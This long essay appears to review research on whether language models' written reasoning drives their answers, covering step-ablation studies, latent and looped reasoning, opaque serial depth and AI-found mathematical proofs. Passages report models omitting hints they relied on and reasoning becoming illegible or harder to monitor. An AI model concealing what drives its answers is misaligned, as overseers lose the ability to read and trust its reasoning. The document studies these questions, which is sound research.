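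The experiment shows that a model can benefit from writing a trace unrelated to its problem. It doesn't show that the first model ignored its own correct traces, because the two models may have learned different methods. Irrelevant traces might work like dots, by providing more positions to compute at. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the model needs a consistent pattern more than a correct one, since accuracy dipped when they trained on a mix of correct and swapped traces. Their test of validity is also strict, because a single bad line makes a trace of several thousand tokens invalid. They report largely consistent results after further training Qwen3 8B, a pretrained language model, but at 8 billion weights this model is still small.

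### Altering one step at a time

Nobody can check ordinary mathematical prose this strictly, but researchers can measure how much each step affects the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, did this for eleven open models with up to 1.1 trillion weights. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately afterwards, and recorded how much its confidence in its original answer moved. They repeated the test with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too. A step's score is the average of the two effects:

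score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose a late sentence repeats an answer the model has already worked out. If the earlier steps are intact, altering this sentence might lower the model's confidence only from 95% to 93%. If the earlier steps have been altered, the sentence may be the only good evidence left, and altering it might lower confidence from 50% to 10%. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.21. So a step the model didn't need can still score well because it would have been enough on its own.

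Zhao and colleagues called a step "decorative" if it scored 0.005 or less. On competition mathematics, over 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's were decorative. Another large model kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of its steps were deleted, but lost accuracy quickly when the highest-scoring steps were deleted. In some decorative steps, a model seemed to check its own work.

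Testing steps one at a time can make written reasoning look less important than it is. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that writing out its reasoning raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on mathematics by 94 percentage points, yet removing a single step changed the answer only about 1% of the time. The reasoning as a whole was essential, but presumably so repetitive that the model could recover any one step from the rest. On judging whether a text is positive or negative, which people can usually do without writing anything, GPT-5.4's steps were necessary only 0.1% of the time.

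In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped three open models after each sentence of their written reasoning and made them answer. They kept only reasoning that had improved the answer. The model's confidence often jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. Google's Gemma 4 typically settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of the text, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Much of the text after the jump read like doubt or rechecking.

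With gpt-oss-20b, Scalena and colleagues then altered a fifth of the numbers on one side of the jump. The answer stayed the same in 61% of texts when the changes came before the jump and in 95% when they came after. The comparison isn't quite even, because the model could still read the intact first part when the changes came after the jump, whereas the text ended at the jump when they came before. Altering half the numbers after the jump changed the answer 28% of the time, so the later text had some effect. A check that finds no mistake shouldn't change the answer anyway, and people also go over a sum again after they are fairly sure of it.

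### What the text leaves out

Written reasoning that contributes to a model's answer may still be a poor account of how the model reached it. Brauer and colleagues describe several tests of whether the account is faithful. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues planted a bias in the example questions they showed to models, and the models wrote plausible explanations that did not mention it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints in the prompts of newer reasoning models. In many settings the models mentioned the hints they used less than 20% of the time, though they did so much more often in others. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found similar rationalisations on comparison questions without planting anything.

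These tests detect what a model leaves out of its written reasoning. A model that uses a hint without mentioning it may still need the steps it does write, just as a student who has glimpsed the answer may still need to work out the units.

Reinforcement learning can also make the written reasoning strange, because a reward for correct answers doesn't require readable steps. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, and its reasoning mixed English and Chinese. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek then trained a version on carefully chosen English text, and that its accuracy fell. *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, by flowshu, mentions that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found "non-standard language" in the written reasoning of models from all the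 major developers.

Such wording makes the text less useful to readers, but it isn't evidence of unfamiliar concepts. English mixed with Chinese is still made up of human words, and a model could consistently use an odd word for an ordinary idea. To find out whether the idea is ordinary, researchers would have to work out what the model uses the word for.

### Retrieval or reasoning

Kambhampati thinks the text is better understood as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. If T is a task and A is the added text, all that A has to do is raise the chance of a correct answer:

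P(correct given T and A) > P(correct given T)

He told Quanta Magazine that it is like mumbling to jog your memory, where the words barely matter as long as they bring back something useful. He also argues that, given how developers train these models, describing a solution step by step should be harder for a language model than guessing the solution. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may read like reasoning, but say that readers can't rely on them. They mainly ask whether the text leads to the solution in any logical way, rather than whether it resembles human reasoning.

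The formula does not settle that question, because a valid derivation also makes a correct answer more likely. The case for retrieval depends on the experiments, especially the one with swapped traces, which used small models and artificial mazes.

Sébastien Bubeck's objection is strongest here. He holds that OpenAI's best models reason as people do and dismisses the critical papers of 2025 as results about obsolete models. He is right that results can change with scale, since dots did nothing for GPT-3.5 but help Kimi K2. But that example doesn't favour his view, because it shows that newer models can do more of their work without meaningful text. His objection also applies less to Zhao and colleagues, who found decorative steps in a model with a trillion weights.

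Outsiders can't check the strongest models in the same way because the companies that make them don't publish the raw reasoning. OpenAI has not done so since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. When OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, the company released a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning, which can show that a sound argument exists but not that the model relied on it.

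Tasks that require many dependent steps offer a better test than ordinary benchmarks. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used the card-shuffling task, but with a list of shuffles to combine instead of two. Each shuffle was one of the 60 shuffles of five cards that take an even number of swaps. An earlier result from circuit theory implies that, once the list is long enough, a transformer limited to a fixed number of passes does no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. Small transformers that wrote down the running result solved lists of every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers erased this text before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance.

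Erasing the written reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights lowered their accuracy on competition mathematics by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything. When producing the final answer, a model seems to use the finished text more like a set of notes than an argument to follow in order. Erasing the text lowers accuracy partly because the text often states the answer.

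The results of He and colleagues suggest that the words matter, at least when a task needs many steps in sequence. But their theorems hold for any text that carries the necessary information, including a private code, so a model could depend on every token even if the tokens don't mean what they seem to mean.

To decide between the two views, researchers would need to test whether changing the text changes the answer in the way the written steps imply. Suppose a model working on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 writes 21, and researchers change this to 22 before it continues. If it answers 51, it has used the number as an intermediate result. If it still answers 49, it has ignored or corrected the change. An unrelated answer would suggest that the text was only a cue. Most of the experiments above recorded only whether the model kept its original answer, so they can't distinguish 51 from an unrelated answer.

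The test would be most informative on long, randomly generated problems absent from the training text, and on frontier models whose developers gave access to the raw text. If the answers changed as logic requires, Kambhampati's account would be hard to maintain for those models. This result would support only part of Bubeck's claim, because the steps might be logical but not ones a person would take.

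### Feeding back a state instead of a word

If models can do useful work without words, developers may see little reason to make them write out their reasoning. Tokens also carry little information. DeepSeek V3 chooses each token from about 129,000 options, so a token can carry at most 17 bits, whereas the vector it comes from has about 7,000 numbers.

Coconut, a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, has the model use its last layer's vector directly as the next input for a number of steps, instead of converting it to a token. The model then returns to writing words. A result can therefore pass from the top of the network back to the bottom without appearing as text.

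Hao and colleagues claimed that one such state can hold several branches of a search at once. Suppose a path forks and the model gives "left" a slightly higher probability than "right". If it has to write a word, it writes "left", and the next step builds on that choice. A vector could instead combine the directions representing "left" and "right", with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so the next step could extend both paths.

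However, such a mixture isn't enough to show that the model is searching, because it could just be uncertainty about a single next step. An ordinary model also has several candidates in its activations before it picks a token, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had "rabbit" and "habit" when choosing a rhyme. To show a search, researchers would need to find both paths growing longer in later states, and show that removing one changes the answer when that path leads to the goal.

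If a model did search this way, it would reason differently from people, who usually follow one path at a time when they work through a maze on paper. Its concepts could still be ordinary, since it would be mixing "left" and "right".

### Running the same layers again

A model can also take unwritten steps by looping, which means passing its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes an influential version by Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025). Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion weights. It runs two opening layers once, four shared layers repeatedly, and two closing layers once. With 32 loops, an input goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

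On every loop, the shared layers receive the result of the previous loop and the output of the opening layers, so information about the input isn't lost. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops during training, which lets users choose how many to run. Accuracy on a test of common-sense sentence completion stopped improving after about eight loops, but school mathematics and programming benefited from more. Another study that Raschka describes found that looping improved multi-step mathematics but hardly changed how much information a model could store. This makes sense because extra loops add computation but no weights.

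Looped models and Coconut differ in how long they can reason without writing text. A looped model has to write a token after a certain number of loops, and it can write out its reasoning like any other model. Coconut passes its state from one position to the next, so in principle it could continue without text for as long as its context allows.

In a preliminary 30-hour project, flowshu applied a version of the logit lens to Huginn, one such model. The plain lens gave unclear results, but running the activations through the model's closing layers first produced readable ones. When Huginn had to add 732 and 359, the leading candidate for the third digit of the answer was 0 until the 23rd loop, when it changed to 9. The model correctly answered 1091. On a puzzle about whether a dog is herbivorous, the probability of the right answer also rose over successive loops.

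A person adding in columns who forgot to carry would write 8 there, because 3 + 5 = 8. Huginn's 0 suggests that its error wasn't just a carry it had yet to add, though one sum is weak evidence. The project included no interventions, so it doesn't show whether the decoded digits affected later loops. Like the other lenses, this one could only return tokens from the model's vocabulary.

### What OpenAI's Astra may do

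In September 2026, about two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model used looping. In Fortune, Jeremy Kahn (2026) collected reactions from AI safety researchers. Several were less worried about Astra itself than about the chance that other companies would copy the technique and take it further.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the depth of the computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka thinks it likely that Astra loops, but notes that the statement would also fit a model that simply has more layers. The reporting was unconfirmed when Raschka wrote.

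Raschka also explains why the distinction may matter less than it seems. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model, runs its 22 layers twice. This takes about as much computation as running 44 separate layers once, but requires storing only half as many layer weights. Either way, the model does 44 layers' worth of unwritten computation before each token, so looping twice hides no more steps than doubling the number of layers, which developers could already do.

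The two differ in how easily a developer could go further. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worries that the number of loops could be a "dial" that OpenAI has set low but could easily turn up. It is unclear whether doing so would be worthwhile. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop improved their model too little to justify the extra computation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but public evidence doesn't show whether looping is a cause.

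### Counting unwritten steps

Opaque serial depth measures how much sequential computation a model can do without writing anything. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined it in 2026 as the longest path through a computation that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as a written token. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed a more specific version and gives this estimate for a standard transformer:

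depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

Here d is the length of the model's vectors, n is the number of tokens in the context, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add many numbers in pairs. Eight numbers become four sums, then two, then one, which takes log₂ 8 = 3 rounds.

For a model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens, the estimate is 60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Changing the design changes the depth:

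| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| 60 layers, any amount of written reasoning | 5,160 |
| 120 layers | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, looped twice | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, state fed back for 1,000 steps | 5,160,000 |

Written reasoning doesn't increase the figure, because each token interrupts the opaque path. The second and third rows illustrate Raschka's point about looping. The last row shows why feeding back a state for many steps would be a much larger change. Redwood Research puts the figure at 17,000 or less for every open model that reasons in ordinary text.

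The measure is useful because developers can calculate it before training. But it gives only an upper limit on what a model could do, and a model with a large depth may not use that depth. A small depth may not be very reassuring either. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, asked experts on circuit complexity how much such a limit helps, and they said it has to be very low to rule out much.

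Under Redwood's version, a token also counts as interpretable if it got its meaning from ordinary pretraining, even when later training has made the text illegible. The measure does not count work done in parallel. Adding a few dozen filler dots would leave the example model's depth at about 5,160, although such filler nearly doubled DeepSeek's accuracy on simple equations.

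## Machine-written proofs as evidence

The companies with the strongest models keep most of the raw reasoning private, but in 2026 they published solutions to several famous open problems in mathematics. The models could not have copied these proofs from their training text. Mathematicians can judge whether the proofs are correct and whether they look like something a person would have written.

### How often can the same distance occur?

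In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. For large n, a square grid gives many such pairs if its spacing is chosen well. In a grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edges has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns the distances of 5 into distances of 1.

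In larger grids, a point can have still more neighbours at a single distance, but the number grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed ε above zero, he expected the number of pairs to stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, writes in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (2026) that a researcher simply gave the model the problem and it returned an argument of several pages.

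The model's proof generalises the grid. We can write a grid point as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this number system the prime 5 splits into two factors, (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is a step of length 1. Using more primes that split this way gives more such steps. Erdős in effect used more and more primes in one number system, whereas the model's proof fixes the primes and uses a sequence of ever larger number systems, in which those primes split into more and more factors. The points of these systems lie in a space of many dimensions, but projecting them onto the plane keeps the unit steps at length 1.

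Suppose a system of size f gives n = 1,000^f points, each with 2^f others at distance 1. That makes 2,000^f / 2 pairs at distance 1, or about n^1.1 / 2. The exponent stays at 1.1 however large f becomes, which Erdős thought impossible. The real gain was far smaller than in this example. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified proof whose exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. One of them, Will Sawin, soon found a construction with an exponent of about 1.014.

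Mathematicians checked the proof by reading it. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI had asked to do so, was quickly convinced and found the argument clever and natural. Most of its tools were already in the literature, including a theorem from 1964 that supplies the sequence of number systems. The main novelty was to let the systems grow. Sawin explains that people were likely to miss this because, in any single larger system, the obvious generalisation of the grid only recovers Erdős's own bound, so nothing suggests that larger systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of growing systems, but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts take a long time and often fail.

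The contributors to the paper describe the method in mostly human terms. Arul Shankar calls it a very "human" but extremely ingenious proof. Thomas Bloom credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a similar group of experts could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying this one, but that nobody had a reason to assemble them.

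The proof was also more complicated than necessary. The model used many primes and had to balance their number against other quantities. After reading the proof, Sawin saw that a single prime, such as 101, was enough. The model had also built its sequence around the number 3, where 2 would have been simpler, and the mathematicians could not tell why. This is weak evidence that the model reasons unlike people, since people's first proofs are often clumsy too.

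### A map that sends three points to one

A polynomial map turns some numbers into others using only addition and multiplication. For example, one map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and another undoes it by subtracting y² from the first number. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. If it isn't zero at a point, different inputs near that point give different outputs. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether every polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can be undone by another polynomial map. The claim that it can became known as the Jacobian conjecture.

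In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found using the model Claude Fable 5. It turns (x, y, z) into three outputs:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the others are as easy to check by hand. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verified the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle, and others published checks in a similar program, Lean, on the same day.

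It was much harder to see why the map works. Terence Tao gives an explanation on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He first notes that the map looks like a "massive miracle". For polynomials of this size, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, but a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. (Three of them have 360, which is still far too few to make this likely by chance.)

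The map seems less miraculous if we think of it as multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be formed with t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3 as the linear factor, so three inputs give the same output. But if we start with t − 1 as the linear factor and change the coefficients slightly, its root stays near 1, so we can still tell which factor it was. With a suitable scaling, the map is reversible near every point but not as a whole. The remaining step is to find a three-dimensional slice of these pairs of polynomials that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao confirms by calculation that one exists, but has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation.

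Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how someone could have found the map without AI. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he started from the fact that the last output factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z), which cannot happen in a map with a polynomial inverse. He took a similar expression, x + x²y + x³z, made the simplest choice at each later step, and reached Alpöge's map apart from a rescaling of the variables. His derivation uses very little advanced mathematics, but he had a large advantage over anyone searching before July because he knew that a counterexample existed and what part of it looked like.

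### An unfamiliar code

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October, seemed much stranger to its first readers. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about colouring the points of a network in which each link has a rule that pairs colours one to one, such as red with blue, blue with green and green with red. If some colouring obeys every rule, we can find it easily, because the colour of one point determines the colours of its neighbours, then of their neighbours. The conjecture concerns networks where no colouring obeys every rule. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that even a poor approximation can then be extremely hard to find. With enough colours, for example, it is hard to distinguish networks where a colouring can obey 99% of the rules from those where none can obey more than 1%.

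Proofs in this area often encode each colour as a long string of symbols and use a test that reads a few of those symbols to check that the string is a proper code word. The best-known code, the long code, records the answer to every yes-or-no question about the colour. For three colours, the code records eight answers, because there are eight ways to choose which colours get a "yes".

OpenAI's proof uses a different code. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the proof completely new and called its recursive construction "some alien craziness" in messages to her husband, Aaronson, who published them in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She also thought the paper was impossible to read without AI help, because it scattered the necessary claims through the text and cited irrelevant work. A Lean proof accompanied the paper, but Aaronson wrote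 the next day that people did not yet seem to understand this proof or almost any of the hundreds released with it.

Much of what Moshkovitz describes is bad writing rather than alien mathematics. The comparison with the "human" unit distance proof is also uneven, because people had used OpenAI's coding agent to improve that proof's exposition before the outside mathematicians published their verdicts. Those mathematicians also had time to digest the proof, whereas Moshkovitz was reacting on the first night.

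New codes are not unusual in this field either. In September Dor Minzer of MIT and two students had rushed out a 95-page proof of a weaker statement because they feared OpenAI would publish first. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), their proof also relied on a new error-correcting code. Moshkovitz thinks a proof using a more natural code may still exist. If someone finds one, it would show that the strangeness came from OpenAI's approach rather than the theorem.

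### What a proof checker tests

Lean is a formal language for writing theorems and their proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts each step of a proof only if it follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions and earlier results. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people meant to prove, so a thorough check must also cover that. On 2 December Anthropic released a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every transformation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes rebuilding the proof and running it through three independent kernels. The audit found no steps left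 as placeholders and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. It also confirmed that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces, as the problem requires. This mattered because mathematicians already had counterexamples for the more general Banach spaces.

One of those axioms is a form of the axiom of choice. Together with the other two, it implies that every statement is either true or false, a principle that intuitionists do not accept in general. The proof therefore uses the classical logic of most mathematicians. A step valid only in some other logic would fail the check, so the proof is strong evidence against the view that these systems follow a different logic, a view that already had philosophical difficulties.

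The evidence involves some selection. Companies publish the proofs that pass, and a model that can run a checker can keep revising a proof until it passes. In principle, a system that was insensitive to validity could produce a valid proof by making enough attempts, but this is hard to believe of very long proofs. Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that in November Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove a generalised form of the Riemann Hypothesis, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, and random attempts would not produce even a small fraction of them.

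The unit distance proof is also useful here because the model wrote a valid argument in one attempt, in ordinary mathematical prose. But the problems that get reported are also selected. Aaronson points out that we hear less about the hundreds the model failed to solve, and Wood warns that one success does not show how often models present wrong proofs as correct.

Their mistakes also look familiar. Huxiu reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts the day after releasing them, and corrected 14 others, because of sign errors, which human mathematicians would also count as mistakes.

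### Discovery and justification

A valid proof establishes its theorem but gives much less evidence of how its author found the proof. Philosophers of science distinguish the discovery of an idea from its justification. Suppose someone announces that 8,051 = 83 × 97. They may have noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). They may have tried dividing by each prime in turn and succeeded on the 23rd, or made a lucky guess. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms the answer but doesn't show which method they used.

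The Jacobian counterexample is similar, since van den Essen's algebra and the geometric explanation lead to essentially the same map, and Fable 5 might have followed either route or neither. When Alpöge announced the map, van den Essen knew that Alpöge had used AI but could not tell how he had found it. The result does make some processes unlikely. For example, Tao's count of coefficients is a good reason to doubt that anyone found the map by brute force.

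Timothy Gowers, in his comments for Alon and colleagues, suggests a way to estimate how much insight a proof requires. He imagines giving an expert hints, coded as yes-or-no answers, until the expert can finish the proof. Someone without the hints could try every combination of answers instead, so he proposes measuring difficulty by something like

2^k + t

where k is the number of answers and t is the time needed to finish the proof with them. Ten answers can be replaced by 1,024 attempts, but thirty would take about a billion. Patience can therefore make up for missing insight only when the hints are short.

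For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hints are to look for a counterexample and to generalise the best known construction. Sawin supplied a third, about using larger and larger number systems while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the complete list would be fairly short. He had misheard the news at first and thought the model had proved Erdős right. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could more easily imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, though he does not claim that this is what happened. He also expected AI to solve problems before long that would be hard to attribute to luck in this way. The Unique Games proof may be an example, but it is hard to estimate the hints needed for a proof that people have not yet understood.

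Shankar had some evidence about the process because he could read the model's chain of thought. It moved quickly through many ideas, mostly for counterexamples, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. That sounds like how a good mathematician works, but a chain of thought may not show what produced the proof.

### Correct but not understood

Some mathematicians object that their subject aims at human understanding, not a stock of correct theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, interviewed by Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, says that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one can check that the answer is correct, but that it would be nice "to be able to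 tell a story". By this standard, a proof that only a computer has checked leaves much of the work undone. Reading the 17.4 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis at one line a second, without sleeping, would take a person about 200 days.

The objection complicates the question of what standards a proof should meet, though it does not cast doubt on the theorems. Mathematicians expect a good proof to be valid and also to explain something, while a proof checker tests only validity. If training rewards models for proofs that a checker accepts, they may become better than any person at writing valid proofs while improving much less at explaining. Their mathematics would then differ from human mathematics, even though both follow the same logic.

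People can supply some of the missing explanation afterwards. Bloom gives a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the unit distance proof helps us understand geometry better. The proof shows that number theory has more to offer geometry than people suspected, but it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Soon after it appeared, Sawin and others used its ideas to disprove another of Erdős's conjectures, on sums and products of real numbers, and Aaronson says that people did almost all of that work. People extended and explained the Jacobian counterexample even faster. According to Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, someone extended it to an infinite family after one day, and someone explained it by the tangent lines of a curve after four.

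Mathematicians absorbed both results quickly because they could restate them in terms they already had. The new code in the Unique Games proof is a harder case. It seemed strange on the first night, but that is weak evidence that the model was using concepts people lack. It would be stronger evidence if experts still could not explain why the code works after years of study.

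## Machine concepts that have no human name

Experts can study the code in the Unique Games proof because it appears in print. A language model might also rely on distinctions that never appear in anything it writes. Pierucci and colleagues make the strongest claim of this kind, that a model may represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call such internal states xeno-representations.

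Their claim depends on the difference between identifying a state and explaining what it means. Even an English description may only identify a state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a text can contain enough information to rebuild an activation without explaining what the activation does.

A state must meet three criteria to count as a candidate for a concept with no human name. Researchers must be able to find it reliably across a range of contexts. Changing it must change the model's later computation or behaviour. Attempts to put it into words must produce weak or inconsistent descriptions, even though the state itself remains stable.

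The last criterion is the weakest because a description can fail for ordinary reasons. For example, a state might mix two familiar concepts, so that one method labels it "sarcasm" and another "tax law". Pierucci and colleagues accept that a state with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning.

Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples of machine concepts that have no human name. One state would make distant words more likely to share a letter, which is odd but easy to describe. Another would respond to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. A person might call all of these overturned expectations, but the model might group them by something more precise. The paper also asks what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second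 incompleteness theorem. They point out that any two vectors have a midpoint, so this one would matter only if the model used it.

### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also give a formal argument that the possible distinctions inside a model outnumber the descriptions people could give of them.

1. A description is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. We can put all such strings in a single list, with the shortest first, so there are no more of them than there are whole numbers.
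2. A property of a model's internal states corresponds to the set of states that have it. Three states have 2³ = 8 such sets, including the empty one.
3. Suppose the model has infinitely many possible states. Georg Cantor proved that any set has more subsets than members, even if it is infinite, so there are more sets of states than whole numbers.
4. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

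The mathematics is correct, but it applies equally to a thermostat. If temperature can take any value between 0° and 40°, there are more sets of temperatures than descriptions, but the thermostat uses only one distinction, whether the room is colder than 20°. The argument shows how many distinctions are possible, but not which ones a system uses.

Real machines store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states, and anyone could in principle describe a property by listing the states that have it. The remaining problem is the length of such descriptions. A thermostat that registers 40 different temperatures has 2⁴⁰ possible properties, or about 1.1 trillion, but uses only one. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are finite, that most of these properties play no role in a model, and that only experiments can show which ones it uses. The formal argument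 therefore contributes little to the main task, which is explaining what training produces.

The argument also conflicts with their first criterion. If researchers can locate a state, they can write down a finite description of how they did it, such as "the activations whose component along this direction is above 2". In a model whose vectors contain 8,192 16-bit numbers, a direction takes up about 16 kilobytes. So every candidate that meets the criteria has a finite description, and the properties that Cantor's theorem guarantees are not among them.

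Nobody could learn what the direction is for by reading those 16 kilobytes. The claim that people lack a concept therefore has to be about what they can learn to recognise and use, not just whether they have a description of it.

### What label-based searches find

A better argument comes from Pierucci and colleagues, who suggest that researchers mostly find human concepts because they start from human labels. Neural networks could represent information in a vast number of ways, yet researchers keep reporting familiar concepts such as sentiment, truth and refusal. They compare this to Enrico Fermi's puzzle about why nobody has seen aliens in such a large universe. Training a probe requires examples that someone has already labeled. Sparse autoencoders don't need labeled examples, but researchers usually judge the resulting features by whether people can label them.

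This criticism is sound, and it also applies to attribution graphs and to methods that output words. It makes the lack of known xeno-representations weak evidence against them, but it gives no reason to think they exist. We should also expect language models to learn human concepts, since they are trained on human writing.

Chess programs help to separate these explanations. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from its activations, although it had never seen a human game. It can't have copied these concepts, so something about chess itself must favour them. A method that did not start from labels also found several patterns that people could interpret, so the familiar concepts did not appear only because researchers looked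 for them. Other patterns may have been harder to interpret.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report what looks like opposing evidence. They used probes to look for six strategic ideas, such as control of the centre, in an 18-layer chess-playing transformer. The best probes were right about 80% to 85% of the time in the early layers. Accuracy fell in the deeper layers, which they describe as "alien", and by layer 15 it was typically between 50% and 65%, where guessing would get 50%.

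A failed probe doesn't show that the model has learned a new concept. The deeper layers have to select a move, and the model may no longer need information about the centre once it has influenced that choice. The information may also remain in a form that these probes couldn't detect.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

People can learn a concept from examples even if it has no name, so researchers can study unnamed concepts by teaching them to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero's strength alone doesn't show that it has unfamiliar concepts, because a program could win by calculating further ahead with ordinary ones.

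AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred in a position with others it had considered and rejected. They assumed that some concept lay behind the preference, and looked for a direction v that satisfied

v · z(preferred, t) ≥ v · z(rejected, t)

at every move t, where z is the network's activation and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For concepts that AlphaZero was trying to avoid, they reversed the inequality. They also kept the sum of the absolute values in v as small as possible, which tends to make most of its entries zero.

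Suppose each activation contains only three numbers. The preferred continuation gives (3, 1, 4) and then (2, 2, 5), while a rejected one gives (3, 2, 1) and then (2, 1, 2). Only the third number is higher both times for the preferred continuation, so v = (0, 0, 1) separates the two. The real activations had thousands of entries, and each direction had to separate the preferred continuation from several rejected ones.

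To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, the researchers used positions where a stronger and a weaker version of it disagreed about the best move. Many of the directions they found were still likely to capture well-known ideas or to fit only one position, so the researchers applied two filters.

One filter kept only directions that could be taught. For each direction, the researchers collected other positions that fitted it. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. In the cases they show, the student improved much more after training on a concept's own examples than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

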